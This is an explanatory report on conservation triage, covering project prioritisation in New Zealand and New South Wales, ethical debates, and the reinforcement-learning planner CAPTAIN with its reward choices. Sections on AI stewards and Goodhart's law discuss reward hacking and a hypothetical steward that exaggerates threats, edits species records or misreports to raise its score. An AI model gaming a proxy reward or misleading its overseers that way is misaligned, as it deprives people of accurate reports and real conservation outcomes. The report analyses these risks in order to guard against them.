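The agency funds the orchid and the frog, which together cost 6 and bring an expected benefit of 1.0. The remaining 4 is not enough to fund the parrot. This is the best use of the agency's money, because funding the parrot alone would bring only 0.9. With a budget of 15, the agency could fund all three, for an expected benefit of 1.9. The smaller budget leaves out the parrot even though its project has the largest benefit of the three, so when officials call a species "hopeless", the obstacle may be their budget rather than the species' chances of recovery.

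Working down the list can also waste money. With a budget of 11, the agency would still fund the orchid and the frog and have 5 left over. But the orchid and the parrot together cost exactly 11 and bring 1.3. A program that compares combinations of projects would find the better plan.

### Results in New Zealand and New South Wales

Joseph, Maloney and Possingham tried the protocol on 32 New Zealand projects. The budget covered 16 of them when all species had equal weight, and 11 when species were weighted by value. Only a judgement about values can decide whether the weighting justifies funding five fewer projects. Ranking by value alone or by threat alone, without considering costs or chances of success, also helped fewer species. These figures count the projects a budget would cover, not the species that recovered. As Brazill-Boast, Williams and colleagues (2018) report in *A large-scale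 application of project prioritization to threatened species investment*, New Zealand's Department of Conservation was the first agency to use the protocol, with extra weight for species that are taxonomically distinctive or live nowhere else.

The Australian state of New South Wales adopted the protocol in 2013 for its programme Saving our Species. Brazill-Boast and colleagues, most of whom worked for the state agency that ran the programme, describe the method. The agency first set aside species that it knew too little about, that needed no active help, that ranged too widely to manage at particular sites, or that lived mostly in other states. This left 368 species (312 plants, 47 animals and nine fungi) from a threatened list that had reached 917 by 2017. The agency weighted all 368 equally and aimed to make as many as possible "secure", which meant a 95% chance of having a viable population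 in 100 years.

Over 18 months, 262 experts attended workshops to design the smallest project that would secure each species. They also estimated each species' chance of survival without the project. The agency offered starting values based on threat category: 0.9 for a vulnerable species, 0.3 for an endangered one and 0.05 for a critically endangered one. Nearly all projects aimed for a 0.95 chance of survival, so the starting values imply benefits of 0.05, 0.65 and 0.90. On benefit alone, a critically endangered species scores 18 times as high as a vulnerable one, so triage doesn't automatically sacrifice the species in most danger.

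However, a species with many threats will rank low partly because of how the agency calculated a project's chance of success. For each action in a project, the experts estimated three chances: that managers could carry it out, that it would control the threat, and that the species would respond. The agency then multiplied the chances for all the actions together. If every chance is 0.9, a project with one action scores 0.73 and a project with five scores 0.21. Adding a backup action lowers the score even if it makes the species safer, because three more chances are multiplied in while the target stays at 0.95.

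Costs over 50 years ran from about A$17,000 to A$23 million per project. Cheap projects tended to rank high, while neither benefit nor chance of success was significantly related to the final score. The agency ran the ranking 10,500 times with different plausible inputs and found that the likely range for an average project's rank was 60 places wide, so it sorted the projects into five broad bands rather than relying on exact ranks. Only three animals reached the top band, compared with nine if they had been spread evenly across the bands.

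Funding the whole list would cost less than the word "triage" might suggest. Brazill-Boast and colleagues estimated that the first 100 species would cost A$483,000 a year, the first 300 A$4.94 million, and all 368 A$9.82 million, so the last 68 would cost about as much as the first 300. In 2016 the state committed A$100 million over five years. That was A$20 million a year, roughly twice the estimate for the full list, but it also had to cover ecological communities and species outside the ranking.

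The New South Wales environment department's *Saving our Species program review 2016–21* (2024) reports that the number of species and communities under management rose from 95 in 2016 to 398 in 2021. Of 294 projects in the groups it assessed, the department rated 262 as on track. But the Audit Office of New South Wales' *Threatened species and ecological communities* reports that the number under management peaked at 450 in 2018–19 and fell to 364 by 2022–23, after the government had reduced five-year funding to A$75 million. In 2022–23, 69% of the state's threatened species and communities received no conservation activity from the programme, not even monitoring. These included about 428 that the department considered a high priority.

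The department told the state treasury that 85% of the species it assessed were on track in 2022–23. The Audit Office calculated 72% after leaving out species with gaps in their data. The department rated the coastal emu population as on track, although it numbered fewer than 100 birds in 2015 and fewer than 50 in 2023. New South Wales managed many more species once it had about ten times as much money per year, but Brazill-Boast and colleagues acknowledge that it is much harder to say how much of the gain came from the ranking.

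### Is triage unavoidable?

Bottrill, Joseph and colleagues (2008), in *Is conservation triage just smart decision making?*, define triage as simply the efficient allocation of conservation resources. They say that managers and policymakers already practise it, often without admitting it, and that critics mistake it for a decision about which species to abandon. On this view, people who refuse to rank species still choose which ones to leave without help, but they do so by habit, popularity or accident. ASU News' *On the topic of strategic prioritization, or 'species triage'* (2017) argues more sharply that funding one species pushes the unfunded ones closer to extinction, and that opponents of ranking hide the fact that anyone is choosing.

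In *Environmental triage* (Pannell Discussions), the economist David Pannell cites a 2010 analysis of 7,000 possible projects to protect Australian reserves, in which the best 5% gave about 330 times the value for money of the median project. Overestimated benefits may explain some of this gap, but even if the true ratio were a tenth as large, an agency that chose projects without comparing them would lose most of what its money could achieve.

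Vucetich, Nelson and Bruskotter (2017), in *Conservation Triage Falls Short Because Conservation Is Not Like Emergency Medicine*, reject the comparison with medicine. They imagine two paramedics who reach a scene with dozens of injured people. The paramedics have only their own supplies for a short time, more help is coming as fast as possible, and everyone agrees that each patient's life matters. A society facing extinctions, by contrast, can decide to spend more and usually has years to do so, and its members disagree about what a species is worth.

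Vucetich and colleagues accept that a single donor or charity can never pay for everything and should choose carefully, but a nation can raise the budget if its citizens want to. A government agency is in between, since it cannot set its own funding but has a duty to tell the public when the funding is too low. Vucetich and colleagues argue that an agency that talks mainly about efficient rationing may undermine this duty, which they consider arguably more important than rationing efficiently while the shortfall is so severe.

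Supporters had already answered a similar objection. In *Finite conservation funds mean triage is unavoidable*, Bottrill, Joseph and colleagues (2009) say that earlier critics had confused the question of how to spend the money available now with the question of how much society should spend. Conservationists should work on both, but campaigning for a larger budget next year does not settle how a manager should spend this year's. Vucetich and colleagues largely agree about the manager, but they still worry that officials will talk about how to spend the existing money to avoid the question of how much society should spend.

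One of their three North American examples is the red wolf. In 2016 the US Fish and Wildlife Service moved effort away from the wild population, citing the efficient use of its resources, but published no analysis comparing the options. Landowners and state governments had strongly opposed the wolves. A defender of triage could fairly reply that this was not triage, and that a published ranking would have made it harder to use efficiency as an excuse.

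Alberta's woodland caribou are a harder case for triage because somebody did publish an analysis. It put the cost of protecting the caribou's habitat from the oil and timber industries at more than $100 billion, compared with tens of millions for killing the wolves that prey on them. The province focused on wolf control. Most of the $100 billion was income that industry would forgo, not money that a conservation agency would have to find. Vucetich and colleagues object that the language of limited capacity obscured whether Albertans were unable to protect the habitat or valued it less than oil and timber. Anyone who sets C has to decide whether to include forgone profits, and the ranking depends heavily on that decision.

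The third example is a backlog under the Endangered Species Act. By 2011 the Fish and Wildlife Service had found that 251 species deserved legal protection but had postponed listing them because other work had priority. A settlement later required final decisions on all of them by 2017. Vucetich and colleagues distinguish failing to meet an obligation from cancelling it. About a third of murders in the United States go unsolved, but nobody proposes to legalise those murders because the police are short of money. Listing a species makes it illegal to harm it, which can help even if the species never receives a recovery project.

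Wilson (2023), in *Prioritisation to prevent extinction*, sets out two mathematical versions of the planning problem behind the dispute over fixed budgets. One maximises benefit within a given budget, and the other finds the cheapest plan that meets a target for every species. For the orchid, frog and parrot, the first version drops the parrot when the budget is 10, while the second requires all three projects and gives a total cost of 15. The same data can therefore support either a rationing decision or a request for money. Wilson wants agencies to use triage in the second way, to work out what it would cost to prevent most extinctions and then raise the difference. She adds that the level of funding is ultimately a social and political decision.

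Other critics want an absolute target. *Conservation resource allocation, small population resiliency, and the fallacy of conservation triage* argues that any system for setting priorities must have zero extinctions as an explicit goal. In this report's terms, that makes survival a constraint. If the budget is too small to meet it, the program finds no acceptable plan. That is useful to know, but the manager still has to spend this year's budget. New South Wales uses both approaches. Its environment department, NSW DCCEEW, reports a commitment to zero extinctions in national parks, supported in part by the programme that ranks species.

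### What to maximise, and for whom

Wilson and Law (2016), in *Ethics of Conservation Triage*, take no side on whether agencies should practise triage, but they dispute the claim that triage is nothing more than good decision-making. Agencies can use decision theory to find the best plan for a given objective, but not to settle which objective to choose, whose interests to include or how to make the choice. Wilson and Law compare three principles of fairness from medicine: utility, which favours the greatest total benefit; need, which puts the worst off first; and equality, which gives everyone the same chance of care.

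These principles can lead to different plans in the three-species example. Suppose the parrot is the closest to extinction. With a budget of 10, maximizing utility means funding the orchid and the frog, for a benefit of 1.0, while prioritizing need means funding the parrot, for 0.9. Putting the worst off first therefore saves 0.1 fewer species in expectation. Many people would accept that loss, but with other figures it could be far larger. Equality might mean a lottery between the two plans, which a ranking by score would never produce.

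Supporters of the protocol can reply that the weight W exists for such judgements. An agency that cares about need can give more weight to species in greater danger and publish the weights for anyone to dispute. This works well for values that come in degrees but badly for obligations, such as a legal duty to protect every listed species, because a large enough saving can outweigh any finite weight.

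Wilson and Law also think conservationists have borrowed the wrong part of medicine. Triage in an emergency department mostly determines how long patients wait, and a central principle is that staff exclude nobody. Deliberately sacrificing some patients for others is a practice for disasters and pandemics, and doctors find it troubling even then. Hospitals also practise preventive and palliative care. For species, prevention would mean protecting habitat before a decline begins, and palliative care would mean breeding the last animals in captivity or storing seed. *Conservation Hospice* proposes hospice care as a better comparison than triage for species that are probably beyond recovery.

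Deciding that a species is beyond recovery is risky. In *Triage Approaches Send Adverse Political Signals for Conservation* (2016), Buckley points out that no scientific threshold separates doomed species from the rest, and that some have recovered from a single breeding pair. He also objects to triage within a species, because an agency that protects only the populations that are large and cheap to protect may lose small outlying ones that are genetically distinct. Brazill-Boast and colleagues concede that protecting a species at only some of its sites leaves it at greater risk than protecting it everywhere, but they accept that risk because protecting fewer sites frees money for other species.

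### Does open triage raise or lower funding?

Buckley's main argument is political. He treats conservation as a game between advocates and opponents, in which each side reads the other's signals. Most governments now treat any extinction as abnormal and regrettable, so it is difficult for a company to defend a project that would cause one. Once a respected conservationist says that some species may be allowed to go extinct, opponents can argue the same for others. Buckley recalls a mining representative who suggested, during consultations on Australian policy, that a tenth of the country's species could go extinct for the sake of mineral production. He expects triage to lose more in future funding than it gains by spending present funds well.

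Pannell predicts the opposite. He says governments already know that they leave most threatened species unprotected, but have not changed their budgets because voters have not complained enough. He expects a published list of species that the state will not protect to cause more outrage than the pretence of protecting everything. He also thinks treasury officials distrust environmental programmes that cannot show results, and would be more willing to fund one that could.

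Neither writer offers data on budgets, but Brazill-Boast and colleagues do. They regard the A$100 million that New South Wales committed in 2016 as evidence that a cost-effective ranking has political value. The programme had received A$7.95 million over the previous four financial years. But the new money was part of a larger reform of the state's laws on land management and biodiversity, so the government may have had other reasons to spend it. In 2021 the department said it needed more money but got 25% less, with the same method in place. The rise fits Pannell's prediction and the cut fits Buckley's, but evidence from one state, without a comparison, is not enough to show that triage caused either.

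The evidence about how people use the information is better. After the Audit Office published its figures on neglected species, the Nature Conservation Council repeated them in its campaign, in *NSW failing to save our species*, and AAP reported them to a wider public in *NSW did nothing in a year to help most at-risk species*. This is the first step in Pannell's argument, but the second, that outrage leads to money, remains unproven.

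People who support triage have still asked for larger budgets. Possingham, who helped invent the protocol, is also an author of the Biodiversity Council's *2025 Impact Report* (Dielenberg, Ashby and colleagues). In its *Pre-budget submission 2026–27*, the council asked the Australian government to spend at least 1% of its budget on nature. According to Mongabay's *Australia is failing to meet its environment targets, argues ecologist* (2026), the actual share is 0.06%, and some 60 experts think about 1% would save most threatened species and restore soils and rivers. The council had also asked the government to extend the national fund for native species by several years. In its *Open letter to PM about the Nature Budget* (2026), the Australian Marine Conservation Society welcomed a "modest two-year extension".

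### When software does the ranking

In New South Wales, software already ranked the projects, removed the lowest and repeated the calculation until the rest fitted the budget. The slow part was the workshops, which took 18 months. An AI steward that drafted its own estimates from published research could rank thousands of species and update the list daily. It could also allow for interactions between projects, as in Wilson's example from Australia, where controlling only the introduced rabbits may lead foxes to eat more native animals.

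A steward that moved money whenever the scores changed might finish few of the many recoveries it started. Brazill-Boast and colleagues revise their ranking each year but do not automatically stop funding a project that has dropped in rank, because species take time to respond. They also warn that funding projects strictly in order of rank could end some that have years of data and strong local support.

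A ranking can also include weights that nobody has labelled as weights. New South Wales set every W to 1, but it also created a separate "iconic" group for species of social or cultural importance, which the Audit Office lists among the department's high priorities for funding, so popularity still counted outside the formula. Multiplying the chances puts a weight against species with many threats, and the initial sorting gives a weight of zero to any species that the agency knows too little about. People who attended the workshops might remember these choices, but someone who receives a finished list from a program will not see them unless the program's builders record each one and show how the list changes without it.

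Unfunded species can also go unmonitored. In 2019 the New South Wales department reviewed the species that it thought needed no immediate help and moved 66 of them to higher-priority groups, some because they faced threats that required action. It has not monitored most of the others since. An AI steward that learns from monitoring data would know more and more about the species it funds, while its estimates for the rest went out of date. Setting aside some money to check on unfunded species would reduce this problem. Recording them as "unfunded", with the price of a project beside each name, would also make clear that there is still an obligation to help them.

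The formula uses a fixed budget, but Brazill-Boast and colleagues could not settle on a total for New South Wales because many partners contributed money and labour. They assumed that there would be enough for every project. This assumption affects the scores when projects share costs. Suppose two species each bring a benefit of 0.6, need 1 unit of their own spending and split the cost of a fox-control scheme that costs 4. Each project then costs 3 and scores 0.20. If the agency drops one, the other has to pay for the whole scheme, and its score falls to 0.12. A smaller budget can therefore make the remaining species look like worse investments. NSW DCCEEW also reports a A$25 million investment that pays for species projects while offsetting the impacts of development, so some of the money depends on harm elsewhere.

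A steward's reports could in turn influence its budget. After the funding cut, the New South Wales department reduced its target for species under effective management from 440 to 230, and in 2022–23 it met the target for the first time. A treasury official who saw only that result and the figure of 85% on track might conclude that the cut had done no harm. An automated steward that reported only on the species it funded would give the same impression, even if no one intended to mislead.

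Telling the steward to seek a larger budget would create the opposite danger. If its objective is the number of species saved, and it can raise that number by persuading the treasury, it has an incentive to exaggerate the threat. Its builders can avoid both problems by keeping the budget out of its control and requiring it to report the best plan at several levels of funding, with the uncertainty in each. In the three-species example, the report would show that 5 more units, added to the 4 left over, would pay for the parrot, with an expected benefit of 0.18 for each new unit, more than the frog's project provides. *Protecting Victoria's Biodiversity*, a report by the Victorian Auditor-General's Office, made similar recommendations to human officials in the neighbouring state, covering both the environment department's advice to government about funding needs and the data behind its decision-support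 tools.

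## Learned conservation policies and badly chosen rewards

In New Zealand and New South Wales, people wrote the formula that ranked the projects, and anyone could check it line by line. With reinforcement learning, the builders write only a reward and a simulation, and the program finds its own rule for where to spend. *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2022) describes an early planner of this kind, CAPTAIN (Conservation Area Prioritization Through Artificial INtelligence). Researchers have since rebuilt much of CAPTAIN, but the original is still worth studying because its builders trained it on different rewards and counted the species that died out under each.

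### How CAPTAIN chooses land

*We built an AI tool to help set priorities for conservation* (Silvestro, 2024) compares the training to a video game that the program plays many times. The game simulates a landscape as a grid of cells in which individuals of many species die, reproduce and spread. Human disturbance, such as logging or trawling, lowers the number of individuals a cell can support and raises death rates, especially among sensitive species. As the game goes on, disturbance increases and the climate warms.

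The agent, the part of the program that makes the choices, has a fixed budget for protecting blocks of 5 × 5 cells, usually one block per time step. Protection reduces disturbance in a block to a low level and keeps it there, but does not change the climate. For each block, the agent receives a short summary, which can include how many of its species are not yet in any protected block, how many are rare, and how the block's price compares with the remaining budget. The summary leaves out how sensitive each species is to disturbance, because biologists could not realistically measure this for so many species. A small neural network turns the summaries into a probability of choosing each block. During training, the agent picks blocks at random according to these probabilities, so that it tries different plans. Once trained, it picks the block with the highest probability.

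CAPTAIN learned by a method called evolution strategies. The program makes small random changes to the network, plays a whole game with each altered version, and shifts the network towards the changes that earned the most reward. It then repeats the process.

The standard reward is the total value of the species that survive. If every species has the same value, the agent learns to keep as many species as it can. The builders can also give more value to distinctive species or to those with expensive timber, or they can ignore species and reward the area protected.

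In one game with the species reward, the trained agent protected ten of 100 blocks. Together they contained 447 species, more than any of 10,000 random selections. The agent did not simply choose the blocks with the most species, since those blocks can contain many of the same ones. Only 421 species survived to the end of the game, because protection could not stop climate change.

### The comparison with Marxan

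Marxan was the most widely used planning software when CAPTAIN appeared. It normally looks for the cheapest set of areas that meets a target, such as protecting a tenth of every species' range. Silvestro and colleagues gave it a fixed budget instead and compared the two programs over 250 simulations. When both chose all their blocks at once, CAPTAIN did better in 64% of the simulations and was 9.2% better on average at preventing species loss. When both added one block at a time and CAPTAIN used new survey data at every step, it did better in 77.2%, and species losses were 18.5% lower on average. CAPTAIN had an advantage in these tests because it had trained in the same simulator.

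The Madagascar test used real data on 1,517 tree species that grow nowhere else, across 22,394 squares of land, each 5 km by 5 km. The budget covered protection for at most 10% of the squares, and the aim was to protect at least 10% of every species' range. The team ran the test 50 times, with different random assumptions about which trees human pressure had already removed from each square. CAPTAIN met the target for every species in 68% of the runs, and Marxan in no more than 2%. The median protected share of a species' range was 22% with CAPTAIN and 14% with Marxan.

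CAPTAIN's rule worked on a real map, which is impressive because it had trained only on invented landscapes. But this test measured how much of each tree species' range the plan covered, and nobody simulated whether the trees would survive there. Silvestro says one of the most important areas the program identified was in the Sava region, where Marojejy National Park has long existed. This suggests the program's choices are sensible, though conservationists had already found that place without it.

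### One planner, three rewards

CAPTAIN can protect species well when it is rewarded for doing so, so we can use it to see how a different reward changes the outcome. Silvestro and colleagues trained separate policies on three rewards, averaged each policy's results over 250 simulations, and compared them with the results of protecting blocks at random.

| Reward | What the agent favoured | Average result compared with random protection |
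|---|---|---|
| Fewer species lost | Blocks that together held many different species | 26% more species protected |
| Less commercial value lost | Blocks with a few highly valuable species | 10.9% fewer species lost |
| More area protected | The cheapest blocks | 27.6% more cells protected, 13.6% more species lost |

The species reward beat random protection in 97.2% of the simulations. Under the other two rewards, species losses varied so much that the differences from random protection were not statistically significant. The experiment shows that the agent could raise its score by more than a quarter without reliably benefiting species, but it doesn't prove that rewarding area is worse than choosing land at random.

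The reason is the price of land. In CAPTAIN, a block's price rises with disturbance, so the cheapest blocks tend to be those that people have disturbed least. Suppose an agent has a budget of 12, and blocks cost 1 in the hills and 3 in the lowlands. Nobody plans to clear the hills, but each lowland block contains two species that will die out without protection. An agent rewarded for area buys twelve hill blocks and saves no species, while one rewarded for species buys four lowland blocks and saves eight species with a third of the area. Someone who bought blocks at random would probably get a few in the lowlands and so do better than the agent rewarded for area.

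If every block cost the same, the area reward would give the agent no reason to prefer the hills, and its plans should do about as well as random ones. The harm the reward does therefore depends on how strongly low prices correlate with low threat, which researchers can check in real landscapes.

### Goodhart's law

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Among reserve networks planned without regard to total area, the larger ones would probably save more species, so area would be a fair measure of success. But an agent rewarded for area searches for the largest network that the budget can buy. That network consists mostly of cheap land, where extra area saves few species, so its area is a poor measure of its success.

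*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the same problem in AI models, uses r* for what developers want and r̃ for the proxy they reward. Reward hacking occurs when training raises r̃ while lowering r*. The two usually rise together early in training, then separate when stronger optimization pushes the system towards unusual outputs, for which the proxy is a poor guide. In CAPTAIN, r̃ is protected area and r* is the number of species that survive. On average, r̃ rose and r* fell, which fits the definition, but the extra losses were not significant, so it is safer to conclude that r̃ rose and r* did not.

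A proxy can also remain useful under strong optimization. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) compares how often the true goal takes extreme values with how often the error in the proxy does. Optimization continues to help if extreme values are more common in the goal, because the highest-scoring options are then mostly good ones. If they are more common in the error, the highest scores come mostly from mistakes. A steward's builders should therefore test a proxy on the plans with the highest scores, since a good match on average plans is weak evidence of a good match on the plan the program will choose.

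*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a stronger result for an idealised agent. If the agent is sufficiently capable, maximising a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, if people limit the agent's capabilities enough, there is some proxy it can maximise that will improve on the present. CAPTAIN's capabilities are very limited, since it can only choose blocks on a map. A steward that could also edit the species records or negotiate land prices would have many more ways to raise its score.

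### Cheap land and the 30% target

Silvestro and colleagues apply their result to international policy, where the amount of area protected has long been a main measure. They warn that governments may choose "residual" reserves, on land and at sea, that nobody wants to log, mine or fish. There is good evidence that many governments have chosen this kind of land, although they do not maximise area as exclusively as CAPTAIN did.

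In *High and Far*, Joppa and Pfaff (2009) examined the protected areas of 147 countries and found that most national networks were biased towards high, steep and remote land, where people were unlikely to clear the vegetation even without protection. This bias predates the Aichi target of protecting 17% of land by 2020, but an area target gives governments one more reason to choose such land.

*Global protected area impacts* shows how this bias can make protection look more effective than it is. Protected land often keeps its forest partly because nobody wanted to clear it. When the analysis accounted for differences in the land, the estimated effect of protection fell in about 80% of countries. Protection still had a measurable effect in many countries, so real parks did better than the area reward did in CAPTAIN.

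Land under little threat can still be worth protecting. *Global protected area impacts* notes that a remote region full of highly valued species may be worth the cost of protecting even if the threat is small. Threats can also arrive later, and protection may be easier to establish before they do. *Making parks make a difference* adds that strict protection of valuable land may only partly remove the incentive to exploit it, and so may achieve less than protecting a less threatened place. An agent rewarded for seeking out threats could therefore also fail, by spending its budget on land it cannot defend.

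The best defense of Target 3 is that its text attaches conditions to the percentage. Protected Planet (2024), the first full assessment of the target, treats those conditions as part of the target's aim. CAPTAIN's area policy would clearly fail to meet them. If countries pursue the whole target, the experiment's warning applies only to a simplified version of it.

But Target 3's predecessor had similar conditions, and countries concentrated on the number anyway. In *Prevent perverse outcomes from global protected area policy*, Barnes, Glew and colleagues blame Goodhart's law. They say nobody would judge a health service by its number of beds without asking whether it had trained staff or whether patients lived. In the decade before they wrote, the world's protected areas had become only slightly more representative of its ecosystems, and the improvement was no greater than if governments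 had placed them at random. Barnes and colleagues also describe "paper parks", which exist in law but lack the staff or money to protect anything, and warn that once governments reach the target percentage, the pressure on them may disappear.

Whether the conditions work this time depends on whether anyone measures them. Klimmek (2026) reports that the global database on how well countries manage protected areas has so far given only limited insight into how effective those areas are. Impact is a better measure of success than area. *The mismeasure of conservation* (Pressey, Visconti and colleagues, 2021) defines impact as the biodiversity loss that protection avoids plus the recovery it promotes, compared with what would have happened without protection. That comparison is hard to make in the field because nobody can observe the same forest both with and without a park. A simulation can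 run both cases, but the accuracy of the comparison depends on how well the simulation models the real ecosystem.

### Restoring 30% of a landscape

A later version of CAPTAIN provides a more direct test of how much the choice of land matters when the percentage is fixed. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, adapted the program to choose land for restoration. They first released the work in January 2025 and published it in a journal in November 2026. Four of the team are co-founders of a company called Captain Technologies. Every policy had to restore about 30% of the land, and the reward was

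R = w₁ × carbon + w₂ × biodiversity + w₃ × budget

where the budget term rewards low costs. The team kept w₃ at 0.5 and divided the other 0.5 between carbon and biodiversity in five different ways.

In 100 simulations of 500 species each, the carbon-only policy increased stored carbon by 24% but reduced extinction risk for only 30% of species. The biodiversity-only policy increased stored carbon by just over 11%. All four policies that gave biodiversity any weight reduced extinction risk for 71% to 76% of species, even when that weight was 0.1 and carbon's was 0.4.

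The team then applied three of the policies to more than 3,700 tree and shrub species in South America's Atlantic Forest, again restoring about 30% of the region.

| Policy | Predicted carbon gain (tonnes per hectare) | Species with no restored habitat |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon only | 69–70 | 42–55 |
| Equal weights | 54–59 | 3–16 |
| Biodiversity only | 30–37 | 2–8 |

Only 34.5% of the land in the carbon-only plan also appeared in the biodiversity-only plan, yet a government could report 30% restored under either one. These are model predictions, but they support the main lesson of the 2022 experiment and don't depend on the agent being free to buy more cheap land.

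The biodiversity reward is a proxy. For each species, it measures the share of living individuals that are in restored cells, with more weight for species in greater danger. If a species has 100 trees and 30 are in restored cells, its share is 0.3. If 50 of the 70 trees outside then die, the share rises to 0.6, although the species has lost half its trees. The agent cannot exploit this directly, because it can only remove disturbance, and the model separately raises a species' risk category if its range shrinks enough. An agent with more power over the landscape would need a reward that also counted the total number of living individuals in each species.

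### Other planners and a newer CAPTAIN

CAPTAIN's original training method scored only whole games, so it gave no information about which choices had helped. *Beyond Expected Value* replaces it with a method that gives the agent feedback on each step. The new reward compares the ecological value of the cells the agent has just picked with the average value of the cells still available, so random choices score about zero. The new method also makes the budget a constraint, whereas the original reward treated spending as a penalty that a large enough gain could outweigh.

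The study tested the new version on a marine dataset from New Zealand with 583 species. The model projected 60 critically endangered and 12 endangered species without protection. The old training method reduced these to 5 and 4 when it chose 1,000 cells at a time. When it chose 50 at a time, the model projected no endangered species, and the new method, also choosing 50 at a time, gave much the same result. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing fewer cells at a time. The new method's main advantage was that it trained in about 19 hours instead of 58. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance.

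Other planners use different proxies. In the Lake Malawi study, the reward was the estimated value of ecosystem services. *VORTEX* (2025) tests patrols against poachers in a simulated park with 400 areas, of which rangers can visit 100 each week. The basic reward is 0.9 for a secure area and 0.1 for one at risk, regardless of how many animals it has, so on its own it would not lead an agent to favour the areas with the most wildlife. The system uses a language model to adjust the reward to preferences that people state in words, so a manager could ask it to put those areas first.

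### What the simulations leave out

CAPTAIN's simulations make protection look easier than it is. Disturbance in a block falls to a low level as soon as the agent protects it, so the simulations cannot include paper parks, which are protected in law but not in practice. In the restoration model, each species' numbers depend on its own growth, spread and sensitivity, and no species eats or pollinates another. The agent therefore cannot learn that saving a plant may require saving its pollinator, the kind of link that Courtois and colleagues added to Weitzman's formula.

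The simulated future can also be too mild to teach an agent to prepare for disasters. *Beyond Expected Value* tried training the agent only on the worst quarter of its games, to prepare it for bad conditions. This did not help, because the final species counts were identical under all ten random patterns of disturbance used to test each model. The simulation used synthetic disturbances and only one climate scenario.

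Real data also omit many species. For the Atlantic Forest, Silvestro and colleagues started with usable records of 4,948 species. They dropped 212 because they had fewer than three records each and another 851 because the computer models of where they live performed poorly, which together is more than a fifth of the species. A species with only one or two records is often rare, though some may be common plants that botanists have overlooked. In the 2022 simulations, the species that died out even under the best policy tended to have small ranges and populations, so the missing species may well include some of those that most need protection.

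The team also had to fill gaps in the data on the remaining species. They assigned missing extinction risks at random, in proportion to the known ones, and drew growth rates and sensitivity to disturbance from assumed distributions. Over 30 runs with different draws, the carbon-only plans overlapped by 94% and the biodiversity-only plans by 74%. Poor data thus make the biodiversity reward look less reliable than the carbon reward. A builder who wanted a stable map could therefore choose carbon, even if the owners cared more about species.

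The gaps are also systematic. The World Bank reports that protection has historically favoured places with well-documented mammals and birds, while plants and invertebrates remain under-represented. In a separate proposal, the World Bank uses occurrence maps to identify 242,414 species that live in only one country or have very limited habitats, and suggests choosing new protected areas around them. This would be a better guide than area alone, but it cannot help unrecorded species.

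More frequent surveys would help even if they were imperfect. In the 2022 experiments, repeating rough, volunteer-style surveys at every step led to 24.9% more species being protected than random choice did, compared with 20% more for a single perfect survey at the start. But the simulated volunteers covered the whole landscape every time, and real volunteers tend to survey near roads.

The cost data are another weak point, because the agent favours land that offers a high benefit for its cost. In the Madagascar test, the price of land was proportional to human pressure, which makes remote forest cheap. The Atlantic Forest study calculated cost by averaging travel time to towns, elevation and the value of crops, which makes remote land more expensive. Both choices are defensible, since undisturbed land is often cheap to buy and remote land is expensive to restore, but they steer the agent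 towards different places. When the Atlantic Forest team added random errors to its carbon and cost data, the overlap between runs fell as low as 51%.

People affect these calculations mainly as a source of disturbance and cost. A village's fields count as damage to the ecosystem, and their price depends partly on what the crops are worth. Poor farmers' land can therefore look cheap, and a hunting ground or a sacred grove adds nothing to the crop value. The restoration simulations exclude the most expensive 5% of cells, partly to represent settlements that nobody can move, but this protects people only where their land is expensive.

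The developers acknowledge the problem. In the restoration study, they suggest removing land that is not really available from the agent's options and adding constraints set by the people who look after the land. In *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues propose including local people's feedback in the reward. Silvestro also says that humans must deal with the cultural value of land and the fair distribution of resources. To do that, officials who receive a priority map need to know who lives on or uses the selected land, information that neither the score nor the map provides.

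## Irreversible loss and the value of waiting

An agency that funds the wrong project this year can correct the mistake by moving the money next year, unless the species it passed over has died out by then. An objective that only adds up expected gains and losses scores a repairable loss the same as an equally large permanent one. While a steward is still learning what a place is worth, the ability to change course has a value of its own, which economists know how to calculate.

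Later work on the value of waiting builds on John Krutilla's 1967 article "Conservation Reconsidered". He argued that technology keeps making manufactured goods cheaper but cannot produce another canyon or species, so wild places will probably gain value relative to whatever people could build on them. A developer who waits can still build later, but nobody can restore the original valley once it has been built on.

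### Quasi-option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, quantified this asymmetry, and Claude Henry did so independently the same year. Quasi-option value is the extra value of delaying an irreversible choice when the decision-maker will learn something in the meantime. The OECD points out that it arises only where uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn occur together.

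Suppose draining a wetland yields 10 in each of two periods. Keeping it yields 4 in the first period, then either 40 with probability 0.25 or nothing in the second. The 40 could come, perhaps, from a useful drug found in the skin of a local frog. The owners will learn the second-period yield after the first period. They can still drain the wetland then, but once they drain it, they can never restore it.

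Owners who ignore the learning compare two plans that they fix today:

- draining: 10 + 10 = 20
- keeping: 4 + 0.25 × 40 = 14

So they drain. Owners who intend to use what they learn will keep the wetland if it proves valuable and drain it if not:

- waiting: 4 + 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 10 = 21.5

Waiting is now the better choice. The quasi-option value is 21.5 − 14 = 7.5, all of which comes from the three cases in four where the news is bad and the owners drain after all.

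Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give the general formula. If K is the second-period benefit of keeping the land and D that of developing it,

quasi-option value = E[max(K, D)] − max(E[K], E[D])

where E means the expected value. The first term lets the owners pick the better use in each case, and the second makes them pick one use for all cases. Picking case by case can never do worse, so the quasi-option value is never negative. In the wetland it is 17.5 − 10. When keeping is expected to do no better than developing in the second period, as here, the owners should develop only if the immediate gain exceeds the quasi-option value. Draining brings 6 more than keeping in the first period, which is less than 7.5. If it brought 8 more, they should drain. The quasi-option value is a price on haste, and a large enough gain can outweigh it.

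A builder could easily make the mistake of adding the 7.5 to the 21.5, which already includes it. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes the kind of value the 7.5 measures from the option value that Dixit and Pindyck made standard in the study of investment. Their option value is the net gain from being able to wait, which in the example is 21.5 − 20, or only 1.5.

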